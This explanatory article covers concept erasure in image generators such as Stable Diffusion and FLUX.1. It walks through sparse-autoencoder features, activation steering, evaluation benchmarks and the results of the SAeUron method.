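# Erasing concepts from image generators with sparse autoencoder features and activation steering

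## How image generators represent a concept, and what it means to erase one

Concept erasure means stopping a text-to-image generator from producing a chosen style, object, person or kind of content while leaving the rest of its output alone. Common targets are nudity, violence and the style of a particular artist. The need arises from the training data. Stable Diffusion, the open model that most early erasure research used, learned from more than 2.32 billion English image–caption pairs from the web. The dataset's compilers had flagged inappropriate images, but *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) notes that Stable Diffusion's developers kept them in. The model comes with a checker that withholds offending images after generation, but Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that apparently ran without it.

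Training a new model on cleaner data would cost too much, so researchers modify existing models. Most change the weights, which are the numbers set during training. Others leave the weights unchanged and modify the activations, which are the numbers the network computes anew for each image. They use either a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, or a steering vector, a direction computed from paired prompts. Both methods are applied at specific points in the network, and the available points depend on how the generator turns a prompt into an image.

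### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise and removes the noise bit by bit. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved this process out of pixel space in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses images into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the diffusion model operates only on the latent.

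Image generation starts with a text encoder called CLIP, which turns the prompt into one vector per token (a word or a piece of one). The program fills a latent with random noise. The backbone, a convolutional network known as a U-Net, takes in the noisy latent, the text vectors and the current step number, and predicts the noise. The program subtracts part of that prediction and runs the U-Net again on the result. Each round is a denoising step, and a typical image takes around 50. At the end, a decoder turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass. To train the U-Net to predict noise, developers add noise ε to the latents of real images and minimise the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², where z_t is the noisy latent at step t, c is the encoded prompt and ε_θ is the network's prediction.

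The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers. Each layer computes a query vector for every position in the image, and a key vector and a value vector for every text token. The dot product of a query and a key determines how much that token's value contributes to that position, so the word "cat" can strongly affect one corner of the image and barely affect another. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the U-Net has about 860 million parameters and the text encoder has 123 million. The model is small by current standards, which is one reason so many erasure methods were developed on it.

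One more mechanism matters here. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed, the same network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each denoising step the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε(z) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z))

If some component of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a guidance scale s of 7.5 raises it to 0.95. To suppress unwanted content, Schramowski and colleagues compute a third prediction, for a text that lists things like "hate" and "nudity", and push the result away from it. Their method edits the network's output, while the methods in this report change its internal activations.

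An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer outputs for one image patch or one text token. Newer generators handle these vectors more simply than a U-Net does. FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, has a 12-billion-parameter diffusion transformer as its backbone. The company published code but no technical documentation, so Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, reconstructed the design from the source.

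FLUX.1 encodes a prompt with two models. T5, a language model, produces one vector for each of up to 512 text tokens, and CLIP produces a single pooled vector for the whole prompt. FLUX.1 also represents the image as a sequence of tokens. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, the latent is a 64 × 64 grid, and grouping its cells into 2 × 2 blocks gives 1,024 tokens. Linear layers convert each text and image token to a vector of 3,072 numbers.

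The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, and each block adds something to them. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, write the step for one block as

X_next = X + R(X, …)

where X is the token's current vector and R the update, which also depends on the other tokens. The running total X is the residual stream. No block overwrites it. A contribution from an early block stays in the sum unless a later one happens to cancel it.

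FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks. In the double-stream blocks, text and image tokens have separate weights and interact only through joint attention, which lets every token use information from every other. The single-stream blocks process all tokens together with shared weights. The model also adds the pooled CLIP vector to an encoding of the denoising step, and each block uses the sum to compute the factors that scale, shift and gate its activations. A style named in the prompt can therefore affect the image through both the text tokens and the pooled vector, and Konovalova and colleagues steer both.

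FLUX.1 has no U-Net-style cross-attention layers, so methods written for those layers cannot be applied to it. Other diffusion transformers can have a different layout from FLUX.1. The circuit-tracing study *DifFRACT* (2026) describes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as having only double-stream blocks, 24 in total. FLUX.1 is also trained to predict a velocity, the direction from noise towards the finished image, whereas older models predict the noise itself. Its two public versions are distilled, meaning that they learned to imitate a larger procedure with less computation. Konovalova and colleagues run the "dev" version for 28 steps and the "schnell" version for only 4, with guidance switched off.

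Someone changing the activations can therefore choose from many intervention sites, each defined by a layer, token stream and denoising step. Generating one small FLUX.1 image with 1,536 tokens, 57 blocks and 28 steps produces about 2.45 million block outputs, each 3,072 numbers long.

An autoregressive generator produces images without denoising. *Infinity* (2024) presents a ByteDance model of the same name that builds a picture from coarse to fine. Its tokenizer represents an image as a series of maps of increasing resolution, each holding what the coarser maps missed. A transformer predicts the maps in order, using the prompt and the earlier maps. A T5-type encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which supply the start token for predicting the coarsest map and also enter every transformer block through cross-attention. The model enlarges all the maps to full size and adds them up, and a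 decoder turns the resulting grid into pixels. Mistakes in an early map carry over into later ones and grow, so the developers had to train the model on deliberately corrupted maps to help it recover. Changes to activations at a coarse scale carry over in the same way.

### Concepts as directions

Methods that edit activations rest on an assumption: a concept corresponds to one direction in activation space, or to a few, and the length of an activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. In symbols, an activation x is roughly

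x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction and each a a strength. To erase the first concept is to bring a₁ down to zero, or below, and to leave the other terms as they were. Konovalova and colleagues take the idea from work on language models, where adding a fixed direction at run time shifts the model's behaviour. The residual stream makes it plausible for image transformers too, since blocks there already communicate by adding vectors.

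Neurons, the individual numbers in the vector, are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron takes part in many concepts. The simpler plan of finding a "Cubism neuron" and setting it to zero therefore fails. For example, suppose activations had only two numbers, with Cubism as the direction (0.6, 0.8) and cat as the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). A Cubist cat with strength 5 on each is then (3, 4) + (4, −3) = (7, 1), so both concepts contribute to both numbers.

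Setting the second number to zero gives (7, 0), which still has a strength of 4.2 along Cubism. Setting the first to zero instead gives (0, 1), which reduces the strength along Cubism to 0.8 but also removes the cat, whose strength falls from 5 to −0.6. Subtracting the Cubism part, (3, 4), leaves (4, −3), which keeps the cat at its full strength of 5.

Erasing a concept is easier in the toy case because its two directions do not overlap. A third concept in the same two-number space would overlap with at least one of the others, so erasing it would also remove part of that concept. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but there are presumably more visual concepts than that. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) argue that some weight edits distort the model as they accumulate because they ignore polysemantic neurons, which several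 concepts share.

The number of directions needed to represent a concept has to be found by experiment. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) could remove any of 50 styles from Stable Diffusion by suppressing one sparse-autoencoder feature at each denoising step. For objects, they had to tune the settings case by case. A filter-like style seems to be closer to a single direction than a dog, which has parts such as ears and paws.

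### Changing weights and changing activations

The two main forms of weight editing are fine-tuning and closed-form editing. In fine-tuning, a developer picks a harmless stand-in, such as "artist" for "Van Gogh", and trains the model further until its prediction for the unwanted prompt matches the original model's prediction for the stand-in. Closed-form editing requires no further training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), for example, solves directly for new cross-attention matrices. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the core of such methods as minimising ‖W·c_erase − W₀·c_target‖², where W₀ is the old matrix, W is the new one, c_erase encodes the unwanted prompt, and c_target encodes the stand-in. Extra terms are added to this objective to protect other concepts.

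Activation editing leaves the model's weights unchanged. Code at the intervention site reads the activation, changes it and passes it to the next layer. The operator can adjust the edit's strength for each prompt or remove the edit, and so can anyone else who has the model's files and code.

### Scoring an erasure

An erasure can fail by leaving the concept in place or by damaging the model's ability to draw other things, so researchers need at least two measurements. The most common source of these is *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark by Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024). They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial service to render every photograph in 60 styles, of which the tests use 50. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images so that it could draw every object in every style, and trained classifiers to recognise the objects and styles.

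The artificial styles have the practical advantage that a classifier recognised them in 98% of the fine-tuned model's images, compared with 56.7% when Zhang and colleagues tried the same with real paintings from the WikiArt collection and Stable Diffusion 2.0. However, a uniform filter called "Cubism" would be easier to erase than the style of real Cubist paintings.

Suppose someone erases the Cartoon style. The benchmark then yields three scores, all better when higher:

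- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images from Cartoon prompts that the classifier does *not* label Cartoon.
- In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of images from prompts for the other styles that it labels with the right style.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the share of images in which it recognises the right object. (When the target is an object, styles and objects swap places.)

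UA can be misleading on its own. Suppose that after Cartoon is erased, the model answers every prompt with the same grey noise. The classifier has to choose some label, and if it always chose the style Crayon and the object Sea, no image from a Cartoon prompt would be labelled Cartoon, so UA would be 100%. The classifier would be right about only Crayon among the 49 other styles, making IRA about 2%, and about only Sea among the 20 objects, making CRA 5%. This useless model would have a higher UA than every real method in the table below. The figures for the real methods are the averages that Zhang and colleagues report for erasing styles. ESD, SalUn and CA are fine-tuning methods.

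| Model | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey noise (invented) | 100% | 2% | 5% |
| UCE | 98.40% | 60.22% | 47.71% |
| ESD | 98.58% | 80.97% | 93.96% |
| SalUn | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% |
| CA | 60.82% | 96.01% | 92.70% |

UCE and ESD have about the same UA, but after UCE the classifier no longer finds the right object in more than half of the images. Real erasure can also come close to the grey-noise model. When Zhang and colleagues used ESD to erase objects, UA was 92.15% but CRA was only 44.23%, and many of the images showed only shapes like waves and foliage, which the classifier labelled as Sea and Trees. CA does little harm but leaves the style recognisable in about four images out of ten.

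Nudity needs a different test, because no benchmark supplies a matching set of labelled pictures. The standard one is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion. Schramowski and colleagues collected them by searching a public gallery for 26 keywords in seven categories, including hate, violence and sexual content, and keeping the prompts behind the top results. Two automatic classifiers judged 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from these prompts to be inappropriate, though one of the classifiers tends to give false alarms. Only 1.5% of the prompts are toxic in their wording, so a word filter would miss most of the ones that lead to such images.

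Later papers usually run the I2P prompts through a model and count the exposed body parts that a detector, NudeNet, finds with a confidence of at least 0.6. Cywiński and Deja report 743 detections for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Konovalova and colleagues report 612 for the schnell version of FLUX.1. Of the 743 detections, 381 are armpits, bellies and feet, so a method can cut the total steeply by putting more clothes on people who were never naked. When Schramowski and colleagues used NudeNet, they counted only exposed genitalia, which account for 25 of the 743.

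To check whether erasing nudity has damaged a model's other images, researchers generate images for thousands of ordinary captions, mostly from the COCO photo collection, and compute two scores. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far apart an image-recognition network's outputs are for the real and generated sets of images; lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its caption; higher is better. In the comparison by Cywiński and Deja, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 14.04 and a CLIP score of 31.34. A fine-tuning method called AdvUnlearn lowers the NudeNet count to 28, but its FID rises to 17.18 and its CLIP score drops to 28.14.

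FID values are comparable only when they use the same reference images, so the UnlearnCanvas scores, which run from 54.21 for CA to 182.01 for UCE, should not be compared with a score of 14 on COCO. Small changes in FID may not matter to viewers. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion raised FID from 14.43 to 18.76, yet about 64% of users in a study by Schramowski and colleagues judged its images as good as the originals or better. Averages over thousands of captions also hide damage to narrow groups of concepts. Kim and Qi point out that erasing Van Gogh may alter how a model paints other Impressionists, and few COCO captions mention an Impressionist.

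## Training a sparse autoencoder on a generator's activations

Even if an activation is a sum of concept directions, nobody has a list of the concepts inside Stable Diffusion. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find directions from unlabeled activations. Training adjusts the directions until each activation is close to a sum of a few of them.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

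The encoder turns an activation x into a list of numbers z, the code. The decoder turns the code back into x̂, an approximation of x. In the version that Cywiński and Deja train on Stable Diffusion,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

where b is a learned offset. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the matching entry of z determines how much of that direction goes into the sum. An entry and its column together make one feature. The activations here have 1,280 numbers and the SAE has 20,480 features, 16 times as many, so there are endless ways to write the same activation as a sum. The TopK rule rules out most of them: it keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. Cywiński and Deja use k = 32.

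For a small example, let activations have three numbers, let b be zero, and let the dictionary hold four directions:

- Cubism: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- cat: (0.8, −0.6, 0)
- night: (0, 0, 1)
- water: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

A Cubist cat at night, with strengths 5, 3 and 1, has the activation (3, 4, 0) + (2.4, −1.8, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (5.4, 2.2, 1). Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives scores of 5, 3, 1 and 2.12. With k = 2, only the two largest scores are kept, so the code is (5, 3, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (5.4, 2.2, 0). The error is (0, 0, 1). Its squared length is 1 and the activation's is 35, so the SAE misses about 3% of the activation's squared length.

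Water scores 2.12 although the picture contains no water, because its direction overlaps with the others. With k = 3, water would displace night, and the squared error would rise to 2.1. This is why the encoder has its own weights. If the encoder's row for water were (0, 0, 0.8), water would score only 0.8, night would take third place, and the reconstruction would be exact.

Training minimises the loss

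L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α·L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error from the example. The second, the auxiliary loss, trains dead features. A feature that never makes the top k adds nothing to x̂, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and may stay inactive permanently. Cywiński and Deja count a feature as dead once it has not fired for 10 million training samples. In the form given in *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the dead features with the highest scores are used to reconstruct the leftover e = x − x̂, and L_aux is the squared error of that reconstruction. In the example, the leftover (0, 0, 1) would pull a dead feature towards "night". The weight α is 1/32, which keeps this term from dominating.

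TopK keeps the same number of features, k, for every patch, whether it shows a face or a blank wall. BatchTopK lets this number vary during training. It keeps the B × k largest entries across a batch of B activations, so some activations get more than k features and others fewer. When the SAE runs inside the generator, k is fixed again. Cywiński and Deja use batches of 4,096 activations and keep 131,072 entries per batch. They found that patches near the centre of the image got more features than the background, though the corners also got a surprising number.

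An L1 penalty or JumpReLU can also keep the code sparse. The L1 penalty adds the sum of the code's entries, times a constant, to the loss. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and penalises the number of features that pass it. Neither fixes the number of active features exactly. When Xu and colleagues tuned both for 64 to 100 active features per activation, the L1 versions had 56 to 121 and the JumpReLU versions had 51 to 226.

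### Choices peculiar to image generators

Researchers adapted SAEs to image models from language models, where each activation belongs to one token and the model processes that token once. An image generator produces activations for every patch at every denoising step, and it often runs two passes per step.

Researchers treat each patch as one training sample, so a 16 × 16 map of activations gives 256 samples. The SAE gets no information about where in the image each sample came from, but its features can still encode position. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to predict a patch's row and column from its activation in SDXL Turbo, with more than 95% accuracy. Some of the features they found respond to specific locations, such as the left part of a face or the border of the image.

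The denoising steps pose a harder choice, since an early activation describes mostly noise and a late one a nearly finished picture. Cywiński and Deja train one SAE on all 50 steps, and they mention earlier work that trained a separate one for each step. Surkov and colleagues avoid the issue by training on images generated in a single step. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, keep one SAE per layer but tell it which step it is looking at. Before encoding, they transform the activation to

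x_mod = x · (1 + scale) + shift

where scale and shift depend on the step. Their starting values come from the generator's own normalisation layers, which already adjust activations by step.

Classifier-free guidance needs two passes, and Cywiński and Deja train only on activations from the one with the prompt. The choice of pass matters even more when editing an image. Surkov and colleagues added a "tiger texture" feature to both passes of Stable Diffusion XL and saw no tiger texture, even at twice the strength that worked in the prompted pass alone. The guidance formula from the previous section shows why. If the edit shifts both predictions by δ, their difference stays the same and the result moves by only δ. If it shifts only the prompted prediction, the result moves by s·δ, or 7.5δ at a guidance scale of 7.5. Surkov and colleagues got the best results by adding the feature in the prompted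 pass and subtracting it in the other, which moves the result by (2s − 1)·δ, or 14δ at the same scale.

To choose a block, researchers usually switch off one block at a time and see what goes missing. Cywiński and Deja found that switching off one cross-attention block removed the style almost entirely, while switching off a neighbouring one did the most damage to objects, though the objects stayed visible. They trained one SAE on each block. Researchers can train an SAE on either the running total after a block or only the block's own update. Surkov and colleagues used the update because they wanted to know what each block contributes.

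Storing the activations takes a lot of space. One 16 × 16 map of 1,280-number activations takes 0.66 megabytes at two bytes per number. Fifty steps make 33 megabytes per image, and the 81,600 prompts that Cywiński and Deja use would fill about 2.7 terabytes for a single block. Huang and colleagues reduce the storage needed by keeping a random sixteenth of the patches. The finished SAE takes only 0.2 gigabytes. Cywiński and Deja trained theirs on one workstation GPU in 28 hours for objects and 59 hours for styles.

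### Dictionaries in U-Nets and diffusion transformers

The designs differ so much that their scores are hard to compare. The second FLUX.1 entry below comes from *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025). The last row describes the TopK dictionaries of Xu and colleagues.

| Generator | Activation read | Features | Active at once |
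|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Cross-attention block | 20,480 | 32 |
| SDXL Turbo | Update made by a block | 5,120 | up to 160 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Update made by layer 18 | 12,288 | 20 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Running total after layer 18 | 64,000 | 64 |
| PixArt-α | Each of 28 layers | up to 73,728 | 5% of features |
| SANA-Sprint, Nitro-1-PixArt | Running total after a block | 18,432 | 64 |

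SDXL Turbo is a U-Net model distilled from Stable Diffusion XL to make an image in one to four steps. Surkov and colleagues ran it on 1.5 million captions and trained SAEs on 4 of its 11 cross-attention transformer blocks, using 384 million activations for each. They measured fit by explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. With 5,120 features and k = 10, explained variance ranged from 59% to 74% depending on the block, and a larger k raised it.

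Reconstruction was most accurate for the block with 74% explained variance, but replacing that block's real output with the reconstruction also caused the largest visible change in the image. The change was 0.26 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference where 0 means identical, compared with 0.15 for a later block with 67% explained variance. The earlier block lays out the composition, where a small error can presumably move things around, while the later one fills in colour and texture. Surkov and colleagues keep reconstruction errors out of their edits by leaving the original activation in place and adding or subtracting a feature's direction.

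Without further training, the dictionaries also maintained high explained variance when SDXL Turbo ran for four steps and when the original Stable Diffusion XL ran for 20. After some early changes, mostly the same features stayed active from one step to the next. For FLUX.1 schnell, Surkov and colleagues trained a new SAE on one million prompts, keeping 10% of the patches. Its features changed images in four-step schnell and in the 25-step dev version, but good results required adding the feature's direction at every layer from 18 onwards. The FLUX.1 evidence consists of example images, which show that such edits can work but don't measure how often they do.

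Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream (the running total) of FLUX.1 schnell. With or without the auxiliary loss, more than 99% of the features died, leaving fewer than 1,000 alive. The SAE still explained over 60% of the variance, because a few dozen directions carry most of the variance in this stream. For example, if one of 3,072 numbers has a variance of 10,000 and the others each have a variance of 1, an SAE that reproduces only the first number already explains 77% of the variance. Learning to reproduce any one of the others would barely reduce its error, so training does little to make it learn them.

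To fix this, they rotated the activations into uncorrelated components and divided each by its standard deviation, so that every component counted equally. The share of dead features then fell below 30%. Dividing by the standard deviations without the rotation worked about as well. The cause of the lopsidedness is less clear. Shabalin and colleagues expected the step- and prompt-dependent scaling in FLUX.1's blocks to complicate matters. They also suggest that the dominant dimensions may encode noise, positions or CLIP embeddings, but did not test this.

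Huang and colleagues worked on PixArt-α, another diffusion transformer. They added noise to real images, ran the model on them and trained an SAE on the resulting activations, using 80,000 image–caption pairs and 40 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Their loss adds three terms to the squared error: one for the angle between x and x̂, one for smoothness across steps, and one that keeps the share of active features near a target. Conditioning the SAE on the step cut the error on held-out data from 0.0126 to 0.0102. The cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, which is 1 for identical directions, rose only from 0.962 to 0.964. Training on a sixteenth of the patches raised it more, from 0.935 to 0.962, in the version without step information.

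Huang and colleagues also put the reconstructions back into PixArt-α and found that it predicted noise about as well as before. This is a more useful test than reconstruction error alone because it measures whether the generator still works. But their SAE uses 5% of its features at once, compared with 0.16% for Cywiński and Deja's, and a sum of more features can fit an activation even if the individual features don't mean much. Huang and colleagues report that edits with their features still have problems in complex scenes.

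Xu and colleagues found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while leaving most of its features unused. They trained 150 SAEs on two small transformers that generate images in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the sparsity rule and the treatment of the input. One SAE on an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance while using 1.5% of its features. Only one of 184 sampled features fired in at least 64 of 1,000 images. In deeper layers, the SAEs reconstructed activations less well but used more of their features. Layer 26 had lower explained variance and higher feature use than layer 2 in all 30 matched pairs.

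The FLUX.1 problem therefore seems to be common in transformers, and a simple change reduces it. Starting the offset b at the average activation, or at a similar central point, increased the share of features in use in every matched comparison. In an early layer of SANA-Sprint, one such starting point raised the share from 18% to 98%, but in the Nitro layer just mentioned, the share reached only about 7%.

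### Checking that a feature means what its label says

Training yields thousands of numbered features without names. To name one, researchers collect the images that activate it most, mark the patches where it is active, and look for what those patches have in common. Cywiński and Deja show that the features they picked for the style "Bricks" activate on the brick pattern but not on the object, while those for "Butterfly" activate on the butterfly in any style.

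A language model that accepts images can name the features. Surkov and colleagues showed GPT-4o 14 images per feature, five without the feature and nine with it at rising strength, and got labels such as "Indoor plants and greenery". This worked only for the composition block, because the features of the other blocks were too subtle for useful labels. Cywiński and Deja also used GPT-4o, which described one feature as responding to the faces and ears of rabbits. Every picture in that test showed a rabbit, so the word "rabbit" in the label is weak evidence of what the feature detects, but the mention of faces and ears is informative.

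One way to test whether a feature's label is too loose is to measure how similar the feature's top images are to each other. For the composition block, Surkov and colleagues found an average CLIP similarity of 0.76 between such images, compared with 0.57 for random images, 0.65 for the top images of individual neurons, and 0.89 for images from the same prompt. The features are therefore more specific than neurons, but not specific enough to pick out a single kind of scene.

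A feature can also miss cases. Surkov and colleagues generated images from the 100 captions closest in meaning to each feature's label and counted how often the feature fired with any strength. On average, it fired in 60% of these images, against 6% for random prompts. Some of the misses may come from poor labels or from images that did not follow the caption. Still, a feature that misses 40% of relevant images would be an unreliable basis for erasing the concept. The usual gallery of top images cannot reveal these misses, because it contains only images where the feature fired.

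Shabalin and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to name the features and grade the names. SAE features got better grades than the model's neurons and about the same grades as features from ITDA, a method that builds its dictionary from stored activations instead of learned directions. But when Shabalin and colleagues looked at the images, ITDA's features mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's stood for things like hats and faces. The grades can miss this difference because they measure whether a description fits, and "blue area" can fit one feature as well as "hat" fits another.

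Another check is whether the features carry enough information to identify a concept. Cywiński and Deja classified images by comparing their feature values with those of labelled examples. They took the values from the pass without the prompt, so that the text could not reveal the object. About two well-chosen features per object gave high accuracy in most steps, but the same number of randomly chosen features also did far better than guessing. Information about an object is evidently spread over many features, so high accuracy does not show which features produce the object.

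These checks all concern when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder. Erasure relies on the effect of subtracting the decoder's direction, so that effect needs a separate test. One option is to turn on a single feature in a block, with an empty prompt and the block's other features off. For the composition block, the resulting images matched the features' labels almost as well as the features' top images did, with a CLIP similarity of 0.19 compared with 0.21. Unrelated images scored 0.12.

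Xu and colleagues tested the link on 1,000 edits, such as turning a dress red. They chose a feature by comparing the wording of the edit with the patches that activate it, then added its direction inside the outline of the object. Their baseline used the full difference between the activations of the original image and those of an image generated from a prompt for the edited scene. With the best dictionaries, a single feature achieved 78% to 86% of the baseline's gain in similarity to the requested description. They picked the best strength for each image after seeing the results, which inflates the scores of both methods. Edits that matched the description better inside the outline did not reliably disturb the rest of the image less, so the patches that activate a feature do not fully predict what its direction will do.

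The effect can also depend on the prompt. In tests by Shabalin and colleagues, an "anime style" feature changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Removing content was harder than adding it, since subtracting a feature removed only small details, and only in some cases.

Surkov and colleagues found a similar limit. They generated pairs of images from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one respect, and moved features from one image to the other. For the same amount of visible change, SAE features brought the image closer to the new prompt than neurons or plain activation differences did in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often just moved to another part of the picture.

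## Finding and suppressing a concept's features in the image backbone

Erasing Cubism with a sparse autoencoder requires finding the features that represent the style, then reducing them while the generator runs. Cywiński and Deja trained the Stable Diffusion dictionaries described above for SAeUron, their method for doing this. Most later methods for the image backbone modify SAeUron or use it as a baseline.

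### Ranking the features

To find a style's features, Cywiński and Deja run 20 prompts, such as "A dog wearing aviator goggles piloting an airplane", in every style. For Cubism, they compare the Cubist images with the images in all other styles. Both sets show the same subjects, so a feature that is more active in the Cubist set probably relates to the style rather than to a subject such as dogs. For an object, they compare 80 prompts about it, with no style named, with the prompts about other objects. At each of 100 denoising steps, they encode the activations with the SAE and average each feature over each set. The SAE was trained only on 50-step runs, but it also worked on these longer ones.

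The score of feature i at a given step is

score_i = m_i / Σ_j m_j − n_i / Σ_j n_j

where m_i is its average with the concept and n_i its average without. Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity, so the score measures how much that share grows when the concept is present. Dividing by the total keeps features that are active for many concepts from dominating the ranking. For the four-direction dictionary from the previous section, the averages might be:

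| Feature | Average with Cubism | Share | Average without | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubism | 0.40 | 50% | 0.02 | 5% | 0.45 |
| cat | 0.20 | 25% | 0.22 | 55% | −0.30 |
| night | 0.10 | 12.5% | 0.08 | 20% | −0.075 |
| water | 0.10 | 12.5% | 0.08 | 20% | −0.075 |

The night feature is slightly more active in the Cubist images, but its score is negative because its share of the total fell. The scores always add up to zero, so a feature can have a positive score only if others have negative ones. In the real dictionaries, only a few features have scores far from zero.

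In an earlier version of the paper, the method suppressed every feature whose score passed a chosen percentile. In the latest version, it suppresses a chosen number of the highest-scoring features. Features are ranked separately at each denoising step, so the selection can change as the image forms. More features score high in the early steps than in the late ones.

### Suppressing them in one patch

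During generation, the SAE sits between one cross-attention block and the next. It encodes each patch's activation and changes the selected features according to the rule

new z_i = γ · m_i · z_i, if z_i > a_i

where γ is a negative multiplier and a_i is the feature's average over all the images, with and without the concept, at that step. If z_i is not above a_i, it stays as it was. This condition prevents the edit from acting on patches where the feature is only faintly active.

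In the earlier example of the Cubist cat at night, the activation is (5.4, 2.2, 1). With k = 2, its code is (5, 3, 0, 0), which is 5 for Cubism, 3 for cat, and 0 for night and water. If one prompt in 50 is Cubist, the Cubism feature's average over all images is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.03. The patch's value of 5 is well above that, so the rule applies. With γ = −1, the new value is −1 × 0.40 × 5 = −2, and the code becomes (−2, 3, 0, 0).

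Decoding this code gives (1.2, −3.4, 0). The night component is lost unintentionally, because the code never included it. To restore it, SAeUron adds back the reconstruction error of the unedited code, (0, 0, 1). The block's output becomes (1.2, −3.4, 1), which has a strength of −2 along Cubism, 3 along cat and 1 along night. Without this correction, the generator would lose the part of every patch that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, at every step. The two UnlearnCanvas dictionaries leave 18% and 20% of the variance unexplained.

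Adding the error back makes the whole edit equivalent to

x_new = x + Σ (new z_i − z_i) · d_i

with the sum running over the selected features and d_i standing for a feature's decoder direction. If no selected feature is above its average in a patch, the patch passes through exactly as it was. (The paper's pseudocode adds the difference between the two codes instead of the difference between the two activations. That cannot be right, because a code has 20,480 numbers and an activation 1,280.)

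Setting the feature to zero would leave any trace of Cubism that other features or the reconstruction error carry. A negative value presumably compensates for these traces, though pushing an activation outside its usual range can cause artifacts in the image. The strength of the push depends on both γ and m_i. A multiplier of −30 scales a feature by −0.3 if its average is 0.01 and by −30 if its average is 1, so multipliers from different dictionaries are not comparable.

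The SAE processes both of the passes that classifier-free guidance needs, and Cywiński and Deja report that generation takes 1.92% longer.

### What SAeUron erases

For the UnlearnCanvas tests, Cywiński and Deja used the benchmark's fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. They applied one dictionary to block up.1.1 for objects and the other to block up.1.2 for styles. These adjacent blocks are in the second half of the U-Net, where the network upsamples its feature maps. The test prompts differed from the training prompts, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

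Styles were easy to erase. Suppressing one feature per style with γ = −1 gave a UA of 95.80%, an IRA of 99.10% and a CRA of 99.40%. ESD removed slightly more of the target style, but its IRA was only 80.97%.

For objects, SAeUron's UA was 78.82%, so the classifier still found the erased object in about one image out of five. Its IRA was 95.47% and its CRA was 95.58%. SalUn, a fine-tuning method, scored higher on all three, with 86.91%, 96.35% and 99.59%. SAeUron averages higher over all six scores, 94.03% against 92.43%, only because it did better on styles.

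To erase nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained another SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30,000 ordinary COCO captions plus the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman". They chose the features that were active for those two prompts but not for ordinary captions. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet's count of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 18, and its count of breasts and genitals alone fell from 333 to 5. FID rose slightly, from 14.04 to 14.37, and the CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 30.89. A rival method, CPE, left 40 detections but had better image scores, with an FID of 13.89 and a CLIP score of 31.19.

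SAeUron had almost no effect on the other I2P categories. An automatic classifier flagged 46.9% of the unmodified model's images as inappropriate, and 44.6% with SAeUron. For hate and harassment, the share rose slightly. Receler, another erasure method, reduced the overall share to 26.4%. Cywiński and Deja explain that their features represent visible things such as cat ears and whiskers, while a concept like harassment has no fixed appearance.

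Several concepts can be erased at once by suppressing the features of each. In the most extreme test, Cywiński and Deja removed 49 of the 50 styles and checked whether the model could still generate the last one. Across three random choices of the remaining style, UA was 99.29%, IRA 96.67% and CRA 95.00%. Fine-tuning methods deteriorated much sooner, in a test that removed six styles one after another. SAeUron holds up better because each style uses only one of 20,480 features and the model's weights don't change.

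This depends on the dictionary having a feature for each style. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only 25 of the styles, UA was 99.76% for those 25 but 51.00% for the others, and IRA for the unseen styles fell to 67.38%. The method could still select features for an unseen style, but suppressing them often left the style in place or damaged other styles.

### Why objects are harder

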